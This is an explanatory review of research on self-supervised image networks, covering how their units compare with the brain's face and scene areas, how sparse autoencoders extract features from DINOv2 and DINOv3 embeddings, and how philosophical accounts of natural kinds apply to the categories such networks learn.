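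Requiring positive weights prevents a unit from predicting a voxel that has the opposite preference. For example, if a voxel's response is 1 to faces and 0 to scenes, and a unit's activation is 0 for faces and 1 for scenes, the formula "1 minus the unit's activation" predicts the voxel perfectly. This formula gives the unit a negative weight, and if the weight can't be negative, the unit is useless for predicting the voxel. When Prince and colleagues dropped their constraints, each group of units predicted all the regions reasonably well, so a good prediction no longer meant that a unit and a voxel had similar preferences. With the constraints, the best predictor of a region was nearly always the group with the matching preference.

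Across 515 new photographs, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.58 for one part of the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds to faces. It was 0.69 for a scene area, 0.48 for a body area and 0.28 for a word area. Units from an untrained network predicted responses substantially less well in nearly all comparisons.

A network of the same design, trained only to recognise people's faces, scored 0.32 for the face area. It could identify the right person about 84% of the time, and Prince and colleagues let it use every unit in a layer. The comparison still favours the other network, because the 515 photographs show everyday scenes and training on faces alone doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a bus. The result is good evidence that the face area's response to ordinary photographs depends on more than facial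 identity. It doesn't show how the area distinguishes one face from another, which Prince and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

Prince and colleagues got similar results from a network trained with ImageNet's labels, so the match with the brain is also no evidence that the absence of labels matters. In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) had already found that self-supervised networks match the brain's visual regions about as well as networks trained with labels.

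### Forty kinds of picture

The correlation between brain and network responses to hundreds of everyday photographs can be high for trivial reasons, such as both responding when there is a person in the picture. Janini and Cichy therefore built a test from the peculiarities that researchers had found in the brain's face and scene areas over about 25 years. The test has 5,152 images in 40 conditions, including round and angular chairs, empty rooms, cartoon faces, and objects, such as houses, that look like faces. They showed the images to 32 people in a scanner and to eight self-supervised networks that had the same design but were trained by different methods.

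Janini and Cichy averaged the activations of a network's face units for each condition and correlated the 40 averages with the face area's 40 responses, without fitting any weights. Across the eight networks, the average correlation was 0.73 for face units and the face area, and 0.93 for scene units and the scene area. When they left out the preferred category, such as faces for the face units, the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.83. The units therefore have much in common with the brain areas beyond the preference used to select them.

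Some preferences that the networks share with the brain have little to do with faces or scenes. The brain's face area responds more to round objects than to angular ones, and more to animals than to other objects, while its scene area responds more to angular objects and large ones. The networks' units had the same preferences, and they kept those for animals and large objects even when Janini and Cichy replaced the pictures with "texforms", distorted versions that preserve texture and coarse shape but that people can't recognise. Face units in the networks and the face area in people apparently respond partly to roundness and animal-like texture.

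In other conditions the networks disagreed with the brain and with one another.

| What the brain area does | Networks that do the same | Networks that do the opposite | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face area responds more to cartoon faces than to objects | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Face area responds more to eyes alone than to objects | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Scene area responds more to empty rooms than to several pieces of furniture | 3 | 4 | 1 |
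| Face area depends more on category than on the size of the picture | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Scene area depends more on category than on the size of the picture | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The face units' most revealing failure was with cartoon faces. These line drawings keep the layout of a face but have no skin, fur or shading, and most of the networks' face units did not respond more to them than to pictures of objects. The units did respond more to animals' faces, and to objects that look like faces, than to similar objects that don't, so they can't be responding only to texture. But they are clearly less sensitive to facial shape than the brain is.

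Empty rooms made up only 0.2% of a sample of ImageNet photographs, which may explain why several networks preferred furniture. Janini and Cichy doubt that the problem with size has a similar explanation, because the networks had trained on crops covering from 8% to 100% of a photograph. They suggest that the networks may be unable to separate an object from its background, so the plain grey border around a small picture affects the activations too much.

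### Why face cells sit together

In the brain, cells that prefer faces form patches. An ordinary network can't reproduce this, because its units have no location beyond the part of the image they respond to. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, gave each unit a position on a flat sheet that stands for a piece of cortex, and trained the network to minimise

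L = L_task + Σₖ αₖ SLₖ.

L_task is SimCLR's loss, which uses no labels. SLₖ is a spatial loss for layer k, which is small when nearby units respond more alike than distant ones. For example, moving two face units from opposite ends of the sheet to neighboring positions lowers it. The weight αₖ was 0.25 in every layer.

The late layer that best matched the brain developed patches for faces, bodies, places and written characters, and neither their number nor their size differed significantly from those in eight people's brains. Face units also overlapped with body units about as much as they do in people. No patches formed without the spatial loss. Adding it modestly lowered the network's linear-probe score, from 48.5% to 43.9%.

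The spatial loss rewards clustering, so clusters were expected. Margalit and colleagues also chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best match with brain data, which makes the agreement in number and size less impressive. But nothing in the objective specifies which categories should have patches. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, found face and scene regions in a similar way, by arranging an existing network's representation of objects on a smooth map.

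A version of the network trained on labels, with the same spatial weight, developed no category patches. This is rare evidence that learning without labels matches the brain better than learning with them, rather than just as well. Margalit and colleagues also measured how many independent ways the activations vary across images, and found about 17 for people, 13 for the self-supervised network and 43 for the one trained with labels. The label-trained network's units may be harder to arrange so that neighbours are alike, because they vary in so many independent ways.

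The self-supervised network still differs from the brain in some ways. It has patches for objects, which the brain region lacks, and one large place patch in the middle with face patches on either side. Its face and place units overlap much less than people's do.

### The case for dedicated learning

All these networks treat a face like anything else in a photograph. Many neuroscientists think that learning about faces and places requires something more. One view is that the brain has separate learning goals, such as identifying people and finding one's way. Another is that each area's connections shape what it comes to respond to, since the face area is connected to regions involved in social life and the scene area to regions involved in navigation.

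The best computational evidence for separate learning goals comes from *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022). The study used labels to train one network both to identify faces and to categorise objects. The network's early layers served both tasks, but its later layers divided into parts for faces and parts for objects. Nancy Kanwisher, a member of the MIT group behind the study, said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network". That is true of the network's design, but identifying faces was one of the two tasks it was trained on. The result is therefore evidence against innate face machinery and for a dedicated learning goal.

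The argument for training networks to recognise faces is that networks trained only to categorise objects are poor at telling one person from another. Face-trained networks also match people's judgements of which faces look alike better than object-trained networks do. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that many well-known features of human face perception appear in networks trained to recognise faces.

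Much of the MIT group's evidence is compatible with the results from self-supervised networks, because it is mainly about telling one face from another, while Prince and colleagues and Janini and Cichy explain how units could come to separate faces from other things. Kanwisher is also an author of the study by Zheng and colleagues, which concludes that exposure to natural images could in principle be enough to produce selectivity for faces and places.

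Prince and colleagues also predict that self-supervised learning could handle individual faces if the training photographs included enough of them. They cite recordings from 33 patients in which face-selective neurons' responses to faces alone matched the features of an ImageNet network better than those of a face-recognition network. The prediction may be right, but it isn't obvious, because matching two crops of one photograph does not directly train a network to represent two photographs of the same person, taken ten years apart, as similar. However, the networks do represent different cats as similar, though they aren't directly trained to do that either.

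Recordings from monkeys suggest that face cells use both kinds of code, one after the other. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques pictures of 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects while recording from hundreds of cells in two face patches. They described each picture by its features in AlexNet, then calculated each cell's preferred axis, the direction in this feature space along which its response increases. If a cell uses one general code for everything, its axis should be the same whether they calculate it from faces or from objects.

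In the patch at the earlier stage, the two axes pointed the same way from about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The face axis then changed direction, clearly reversing along the main dimensions in 62% of the cells, while the object axis did not change. The late responses also carried more information about which face the monkey was looking at. Shi and colleagues interpret the change as a switch from detecting a face to identifying it. AlexNet's units did not show the same split between axes. The networks of Prince and colleagues and of Janini and Cichy also produce one fixed activation per picture, so they can at best model the first tenth of a second.

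That early stage does look general. The axes that Shi and colleagues calculated from objects alone pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) reports a related result. Models trained to predict the face area's responses from pictures without any faces still responded most to faces. The responses of a cell or an area to clocks, fruit and furniture are apparently enough to predict that it will respond strongly to a face.

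Shi and colleagues say their finding resolves the old debate about whether the code for faces is special, and it may do so for the code that adult monkeys use. But recordings from adults can't show whether a special code results from a dedicated goal, from inborn wiring, or from general learning in a brain whose cells influence one another over time.

Self-supervised networks fail more clearly outside the face and scene areas. Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, found a region on the side of the brain where responses to bodies, hands, tools and other things that people handle overlap. A hand doesn't look much like a hammer, but the two are connected because people hold hammers in their hands. In a doctoral thesis, Cortinovis reports that networks with units arranged on a sheet consistently fail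 to reproduce this layout, though they capture parts of the layout on the underside of the brain. This is a better argument for goals related to behaviour than anything about faces, because here learning from pictures has been tried and has not been enough.

A network that develops face units without labels shows that labels are unnecessary and that a brain could do the same, but not that brains do. Networks trained with labels also develop face units and predict brain responses about as well, so the units alone don't reveal which kind of learning produced them. Children also see people who smile back at them, and may be born with a tendency to look at faces, neither of which is part of ImageNet. Experiments on infants, and on animals raised without seeing faces, provide more direct evidence about how face recognition develops in brains.

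Janini and Cichy make the same point about their own study, which included no networks with a dedicated goal. They propose using their 40 conditions to compare general networks with ones given further training on faces. If that training gave the units a preference for cartoon faces and for eyes without disrupting their other preferences, it would be good evidence that a dedicated goal provides something general learning does not.

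## Whether a category is stored in one unit or across many

A search through single units may miss much of what a network has learned. For example, the face units that AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed were essential as a group, although they were only weakly selective for faces.

### A unit, a direction or a region

A network can represent cats in at least three ways. The simplest is a single unit that activates strongly for cats and weakly for everything else.

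The second is a direction in the space of embeddings, formed by several units together. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 for cats and dogs, and another has an activation of 1 for cats and cars. Neither unit separates cats from both dogs and cars, but their sum does, because it is 2 for cats and 1 for dogs and cars. A direction is a list of weights, one for each unit, and an image's position along it is the weighted sum of its activations. A linear probe uses labels to find such a direction. A single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero.

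The third is a region, a bounded part of the space that contains the embeddings of cats. Orange is a region of colour space in the same way. Moving from red towards yellow leads into orange and then out again, so being further along the line doesn't necessarily make a colour more orange. A vote among nearest neighbours, which Caron and colleagues used to test DINO, works for regions of many shapes.

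Much of DINOv2's information about categories must be in combinations of units. Its best single unit for cats had an AUC of only 0.78, but a linear probe on a network trained by the same method correctly sorted 84.4% of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

### More features than units

A network may spread its features over many units because it has more features than units. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and represents three features as follows.

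| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Car | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Cat | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Unit 1 has a positive activation for horses and cats, and unit 2 for horses and cars, so neither unit represents a single category. To read a feature, we multiply an image's two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and add the results. For a picture of a cat, this gives 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for both "horse" and "car". Replacing negative results with zero leaves only "cat".

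The arrangement works less well when features occur together. A picture of a horse and a cat produces activations of 0.97 and −0.26, which give 0.5 for each animal instead of 1. If all three things are present, both activations are zero and the layer carries no information about any of them. Superposition is therefore useful only if most features are absent from most images. Hundreds of units can hold a great many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and these interfere much less.

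In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested whether directions are easier to interpret than units. They took the five images that produced the highest activation along each direction and used another network to measure how alike the images looked. To check this measure, they used it to repeat an earlier experiment in which people had guessed which of two images would strongly activate a unit. The automatic guesses agreed with people's reasonably well in early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71, but less well in later ones. They therefore concentrated on an early layer of 256 units in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a labelled collection of images in ten categories.

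The best directions came from k-means, a method that sorts images into groups with similar activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. The top images for these directions looked more alike than those for single units, even when k-means used only the more interpretable half of the units. Klindt and colleagues found much the same in three sets of brain recordings.

K-means is designed to group similar images, which makes its advantage over units less impressive. The advantage was also largest when the team measured similarity by colour, and smaller when they measured it by category. The result is decent evidence that an early layer spreads simple visual properties over several units, but it provides little evidence about how categories such as cats are stored.

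It is also compatible with the control that Bau and colleagues ran on a network trained with labels. Random mixtures of units matched far fewer human concepts than individual units did, but other directions could still match concepts better than the units do.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben separates the claim that networks learn human concepts from the claim that they store those concepts in single units. Researchers often make the two claims together. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing it takes away what the concept contributes to the network's predictions.

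Freiesleben thinks that networks, mainly ones trained with labels, probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't have. Features learned for one task often work for another, which is evidence that networks learn human concepts, but adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, are evidence against it. He finds the evidence that single units represent concepts very weak, because units often respond only loosely to the concept they supposedly represent and don't play its role. However, his two conditions, that a part of the network respond closely to a concept and play its role, allow that part to be a combination of units. The face units that Prince and colleagues lesioned come closer to meeting both conditions as a group than any one of them is likely to alone.

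### Taking an embedding apart

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what to look for. Most now use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. For a vision transformer, its input x may be the embedding of a whole image or of a single patch. The basic version computes

f(x) = max(0, W₁(x − b₂) + b₁),

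x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂,

and training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x).

W₁ and W₂ contain weights, and b₁ and b₂ are adjustable constants. Each fⱼ(x) is the amount of one feature in that image or patch, and column j of W₂ is that feature's direction. The columns are called the dictionary, which normally has many more features than the embedding has units. Like Olshausen and Field's 1996 objective, this one combines a reconstruction error with a penalty for activity, but the error is measured on embeddings instead of pixels.

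In the two-unit example, an autoencoder with a cat direction can rebuild the embedding of a cat, (0.26, −0.97), with one feature at an amount of 1. If its directions only ran along the units, it would need amounts of 0.26 and 0.97, which add up to 1.23 and so give a higher penalty for the same error. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest features for each input, a design called TopK.

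The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every embedding is a sum of a few directions from a large, nearly perpendicular set. In the usual version, those directions should also correspond to things people can understand, but L does not require this.

### Rabbits, toilets and fish fins

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a DINOv2 network with 768 units in its embedding. It used 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 8 of which were active for each patch. The autoencoder accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the embeddings.

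Fel and colleagues next looked for the features that mattered most to a linear probe trained to name ImageNet's categories. For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three was a feature that fired on patches around the animal but not on the animal itself. It stopped firing when they masked the animal, so it wasn't responding to grass or carpet. They call these "Elsewhere" features and interpret them as meaning that the animal is in the picture but not in this patch. A search that starts from a human concept, like the 2012 search for a face unit, would have missed them.

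None of the features came close to lying along a single unit. On a scale where 1 means a direction depends on only one unit and random directions score about 0.2, the features scored only slightly above random. This version of the autoencoder may have contributed, because it required every feature to be a weighted average of real embeddings, and such averages rarely point along one unit.

Fel and colleagues also doubt that directions are the right description. Their features were further from perpendicular than the hypothesis requires, and some pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, pointed in nearly opposite directions. They propose regions instead, with each embedding the sum of several weighted averages. One average places the patch among animals, another among colours and another among textures. The weights in each average are positive and add up to 1, so a patch can be entirely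 "rabbit" among the animals but no more than that. This is plausible because each attention head in a vision transformer outputs a weighted average. Some signs in the data support the idea, but it remains a proposal.

For counting categories, it matters whether a dictionary recovers groupings that people have already marked. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on DINOv3's embeddings of ImageNet photographs and tested them on ADE20K, a collection of scenes where people had outlined things such as persons and toilets. For each class, they took the best-matching feature and measured its average precision, which is 1 if the feature ranks every patch of that class above all other patches.

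| Method | Mean average precision | Classes whose best feature scored at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Principal components analysis | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Nested TopK autoencoder | 0.389 | 57.6% |

K-means came last here, although it had beaten a sparse autoencoder in the experiment by Klindt and colleagues. The choice of score probably explains much of the difference. When Beattie and colleagues looked only at the 16 patches that activated each feature most, k-means had slightly higher precision than the basic autoencoder (0.795 against 0.748). The top patches for a k-means feature mostly belonged to its class, but the feature missed most of that class, like the lamp unit whose top 60 images all showed lamps.

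The same method, trained on 56,300 photographs of fish, recovered body parts such as heads, dorsal fins and eyes. For seven of the ten parts that people had marked, the best feature scored at least 0.3, and the average over all ten was 0.543. Rarer parts generally scored lower. In a third test, the researchers ranked features by how well they separated pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. For each pair, an expert judged that three to five of the top five features matched traits already known to distinguish the two subspecies.

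The autoencoders learned these features without labels, which is strong evidence that DINOv3's embeddings contain the anatomy of a fish in a form that is fairly easy to extract. But labels were used to find the matching feature in the scene and fish tests, and species labels were used to rank the butterfly features. Nothing in the dictionary marked the dorsal-fin feature as more real than the thousands of others. More than 40% of the scene classes had no feature that reached 0.3.

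### A different dictionary each time

A dictionary would be better evidence of how a network divides up the world if repeating the analysis produced the same dictionary. In an earlier study, *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that it often doesn't. They trained the same autoencoder four times on the same embeddings, changing only the random seed. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5, where identical dictionaries would score 1.

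The researchers take this to mean that, to a first approximation, half the features reappear in a rerun and half are new. Every feature turning by 60 degrees could produce the same average, which would be no more reassuring. The second most important feature for recognising rabbits in one run had no real counterpart in another, where the closest match had a similarity of 0.58.

To fix this, they required each feature to be a weighted average of real embeddings, as the later DINOv2 study also did. This made the dictionaries much more stable, and a slightly relaxed version rebuilt the embeddings about as well as ordinary autoencoders. A dictionary must be stable to be trusted, but stability doesn't show that it is correct. Every run now has the same anchor points, so the runs would agree more even if the rule poorly described how DINOv2 represents rabbits.

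### One concept in several pieces

Even within a single run, one concept can be divided among several features. One feature may respond to some patches of a lawn and another to the rest, leaving gaps in each feature's map. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace part of the problem to the objective, which treats each patch as independent of its neighbours, so shuffling the patches of a photograph would not change the loss.

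If four patches in a row show the same cat, an autoencoder might use one cat feature for all four or alternate between two, with an amount of 1 per patch either way. The ordinary penalty is 4 in both cases. Penalising the squared differences between neighbouring patches as well adds nothing for the single feature, but adds 2 at each of the three boundaries for the alternating pair, or 6 in total.

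Mencattini and colleagues added a term of this kind for one part of each patch's description and left a second part free to capture local detail, such as edges and small objects. On artificial data with known features, the new version recovered those features better in 288 of 300 comparisons. Some advantage was to be expected because the artificial data also had spatial structure, although the team deliberately did not generate the data from their own model.

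The more important test used DINOv2's embeddings of ADE20K scenes. For each class, Mencattini and colleagues calculated the best single feature's F1 score as a percentage of the score of a linear probe trained with labels. With TopK, this rose from 57.5 to 65.4 percent. A measure of whether patches in the same outlined region received similar features rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The new version reconstructed the embeddings less accurately, mostly in fine detail. DINOv2 was unchanged, so single features matched classes such as "grass" and "staircase" better only because the new version made a different assumption about patches.

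Comparisons with human annotations show the same splitting. Klotz and colleagues compared the best single feature for each annotated concept with a group of up to three, counting the concept as present if any feature in the group was active. The groups consistently matched the annotations better. Making the dictionary larger didn't reliably improve the match. On bird photographs embedded by CLIP, one design matched the annotations best with 256 features, another with 512 and a third with 2,048.

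In the third design, TopK, features from larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but were much worse at responding correctly when the researchers changed one property of a bird. A better match can therefore be misleading, apparently because larger dictionaries offer more features that happen to occur alongside a property without representing it.

Some features that look like fragments of one category, however, represent different properties. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that fire on nearly the same regions of nearly the same images, so anyone comparing only their top images would have merged them. When the researchers turned each feature up or down in the embeddings and converted the result back into a picture, one changed whether a pattern was present and the other changed how dense it was.

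Gu and colleagues also measured how much such evidence helps. They showed a commercial AI model information about one of 1,000 features and had it predict which of two similar photographs would activate the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For DINOv3 features on a set of bird photographs, the model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only the most activating images and 74.8% when it also saw the least activating images and the altered pictures. On ImageNet, adding the altered pictures to the other two kinds of image lowered its accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. The model still chose wrongly about a quarter of the time on both sets, so even good descriptions of these features leave out a lot.

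### Dictionaries with random parts

A more serious objection is that the features may look meaningful even when the autoencoder has learned very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built 100-unit embeddings from a stock of 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary with exactly 3,200 entries.

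When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the embeddings, so an autoencoder can evidently rebuild embeddings quite well from the wrong features. How many features it gets right depends heavily on its design. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and another design recovered only 3.

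Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real embeddings from language models, with some parts of the autoencoders fixed at random, or nearly so. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour.

One of the baselines is less random than it sounds. Each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other, so it can learn a good deal. The scores are still a reason for caution, because they barely reflected how little freedom the directions had.

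The warning applies less to some tests of vision networks. When Klotz and colleagues tried an untrained autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings, it matched human annotations clearly less well than a trained one and scored almost zero on the altered pictures. But one popular measure hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and another gave the untrained one a higher score. The features found in DINOv3 can't be dismissed as noise, because Beattie and colleagues checked them against human outlines, which is much stronger evidence than a set of attractive top images.

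*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several such measures across DINOv2 and two other networks, three autoencoder designs and three image collections. In all 27 combinations, the autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation. To measure interpretability, the team had a language model guess what a feature stood for from captions of patches in the images that activated it most, then predict its activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

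The language model's scores correlated moderately with people's (0.62), but this figure comes from only 14 images and two features. More importantly, the interpretability score had no strong correlation with any of the standard measures, including how similar a feature's top images are. Dictionaries that gave sparser descriptions also had directions that were further from perpendicular, whereas the hypothesis requires both sparse descriptions and nearly perpendicular directions.

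This is a problem for the measures more than for the hypothesis. About half of all features were active for any patch in the basic design, and about a fifth in the TopK design, so neither was very sparse. The third design kept fewer than 1% active and had the highest average interpretability, about 0.35. The captions also lose visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score may reflect a poor caption instead of a meaningless feature. Still, there is little reason to expect a dictionary that does well on one of these measures to do well on the others.

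### One cat feature or ten

The method can change the number of categories, as a simple example shows. Suppose a network has seen ten equally common breeds of cat. Its embedding for each cat is the sum of a part shared by all cats and a part specific to the breed. All these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

Two different dictionaries could each rebuild every cat perfectly. The first has eleven features, one for cats in general and one for each of ten breeds. Each cat activates two of them, for a total penalty of 2 before weighting. The second has ten features, each combining the shared part with one breed. Each cat activates only one, at 1.41, so the penalty before weighting is 1.41. Ordinary training favours the second dictionary, which has no feature for cats in general, because its penalty is lower.

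If there is room for only one feature, the best choice points mostly along the shared part. It leaves an average squared error of 0.9, compared with 1.35 for a feature that fits one breed exactly. The nested autoencoders that Beattie and colleagues used must also rebuild embeddings with only the first few features in the dictionary, which encourages a general feature at the start. The same cat embeddings can therefore yield one, ten or eleven features.

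Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary before training begins. Fel and colleagues set it to 32,000 features for DINOv2, and Beattie and colleagues set it to 16,384 for DINOv3. Neither number is an estimate of how many kinds of thing there are in photographs or in the world. If a dictionary has a feature for tabbies and none for cats, that doesn't show that tabbies are a more basic category than cats.

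The choice of dictionary doesn't affect whether the embeddings of cats have something in common. In the example, adding up the ten breed features gives 1.41 for every cat and 0 for anything that shares none of these parts. A linear probe would find the same shared direction without any dictionary.

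## What makes a category natural

Photographs of cats have enough in common for a linear probe to find a cat direction in DINOv2's embeddings. Cats themselves have much more in common, including properties that no photograph shows. If one cat can't taste sugar, for example, the next one probably can't either. Natural kinds support inferences like this one, from some members to others and from visible properties to hidden ones.

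The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts such groups with "round and green things". These include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which share nothing else. A network could easily learn this category from photographs, but the category would be almost useless for predicting anything else about its members.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) requires a natural kind to reflect the structure of the world rather than people's interests and actions. Philosophers disagree about what this takes beyond having members that look alike.

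### Essence, similarity, mechanism and purpose

On the traditional view, every natural kind has an essence, a property that all its members must have and nothing else has. This property is often internal and microscopic. Water's essence would be its chemical composition, H₂O. Putnam (1973) imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, and he held that this liquid isn't water.

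The idea that kinds have essences fits chemistry better than biology. Khalidi (2013) notes in *Naturalizing Kinds* that most biologists now think no set of genes or traits belongs to every member of a species and to nothing else. Even with water, people's everyday use of the word doesn't closely follow the chemical essence. In experiments described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people didn't count tea as water, though they believed it was almost entirely H₂O. They did count sewer water, which contains much less H₂O.

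Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, approached the subject through a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet we expect emeralds to stay green. Goodman called properties like green "projectible", meaning we can extend them from known cases to new ones, but he found no independent way to tell which properties are projectible.

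Quine starts from an "innate flair" for natural kinds, an inborn sense of which things are similar that natural selection has presumably tuned to regularities that mattered to our ancestors. By this standard, looking alike can be enough to make things a kind. Science then replaces it with better standards. "Color is king in our innate quality space", Quine wrote, "but undistinguished in cosmic circles". Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare animals by ancestry or genes, which puts a dolphin closer to a cow than to a shark. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes this change as a move away from "the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity".

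Quine expected mature sciences to do without the general notion of a kind. Khalidi replies that a group can still be a natural kind when scientists define it by shared molecules or genes, and he seems right.

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds requires that members of a kind share a cluster of properties, though no member needs all of them, and that some mechanism explain why the properties occur together. *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon, 2014) describes this account as becoming the received view. Cats tend to have whiskers, retractable claws and good night vision because they interbreed, share ancestors and face similar environmental pressures. A cat born without whiskers is still a cat, because the same mechanisms produced its other properties. *William Whewell, Cluster Theorist of Kinds* (Ward, 2023) finds the idea of kinds as clusters in Whewell's nineteenth-century philosophy,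 so the mechanism is the newer part of Boyd's account.

Critics mostly object to the mechanism. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, describes two rival theories that don't require it. Khalidi requires only that the properties cause one another in some way, as the stages of a virus's life cycle do. Matthew Slater requires only that the cluster be stable, for whatever reason. Marc Ereshefsky objects instead that biologists classify by ancestry when ancestry and similarity conflict, whereas Boyd's account favours similarity. Some of these objections may not apply to Boyd's own theory, since Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that the popular version differs from it.

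John Dupré holds that nature contains many overlapping divisions and that no single classification is best for every purpose, a view he calls promiscuous realism. A cook and a botanist can sort the same plants differently and both be right. On this view, a classification must reflect real differences between things and serve a purpose, even an ordinary one.

Khalidi agrees that classifications can cut across one another, but gives priority to those that people use to find things out. His counterexample is "aquarium fish", a category that includes lionfish and excludes cod because of what people like to look at. Once we know a fish belongs to it, there is nothing further to discover. Brigandt disagrees, arguing that practical, ethical and political aims also help settle where a kind's boundaries lie. He would drop the term "natural kind" because it hides those aims.

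Boyd's account is the most useful of the four for judging what a network has learned. Few things that people photograph have an essence, while Dupré's view excludes very few of the categories people name. Boyd requires that something cause the properties to occur together, which guards against treating a group as natural when its properties occur together only because of how someone chose the photographs.

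### Easy to name, easy to see

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people prefer to name things at a middle level of generality, which they called the basic level. Most people who see a picture of a kitchen chair call it a "chair" rather than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair". Children tend to learn such words early, and people are quick to match them to pictures. One reason is that chairs have similar overall shapes, whereas pieces of furniture such as lamps and sofas do not, and a kitchen chair differs only slightly from other chairs.

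Basic-level categories need not be natural kinds. For most people in cities, "tree" is a basic-level category, but trees have evolved many times in separate groups of plants, and an oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. The basic level also depends on what the observer knows. Later experiments found that dog experts name breeds about as readily as they say "dog".

Researchers mostly search networks for basic-level categories, such as cats, chairs and buses. Finding a unit or a direction for one of these categories is good evidence that the same things are easy to tell apart for the network and for people. This similarity is only indirect evidence about natural kinds.

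Being easy to tell apart by sight doesn't make a category natural either, as the round green things show. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) gives the even less promising example of the objects currently in one person's visual field, a group that supports hardly any inferences about new members. The contents of a single photograph are a similar group, so any natural kinds that a network learns by matching crops must come from regularities across many photographs.

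Some real differences, on the other hand, are hard to see, like those between the mimicking butterfly subspecies that Beattie and colleagues used.

### From cats to watermarks

The table applies the four accounts to categories an image network might learn. Philosophers have argued over only some of these cases, so the other verdicts follow from what each account requires. For Quine, a group can be a kind by our inborn standard of similarity ("eye"), by a scientific standard, or by both.

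| Category | Shared essence | Quine | Boyd | Dupré | Could a network find it in photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic cats | Only if descent counts | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human faces | No | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog breeds | Only if descent counts | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chairs | No | Eye | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Weeds | No | Neither | No | Yes | Only typical ones |
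| Fish, without whales | No | Both | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Fish, with whales | No | Eye | No | At first yes, later no | Possibly |
| Jade | No | Eye | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jadeite alone | Yes | Science | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Cats and toy cats together | No | Eye | No | Only if useful | Probably |
| Pictures with one watermark | No | Eye | Yes, as pictures | Yes, as pictures | Yes |

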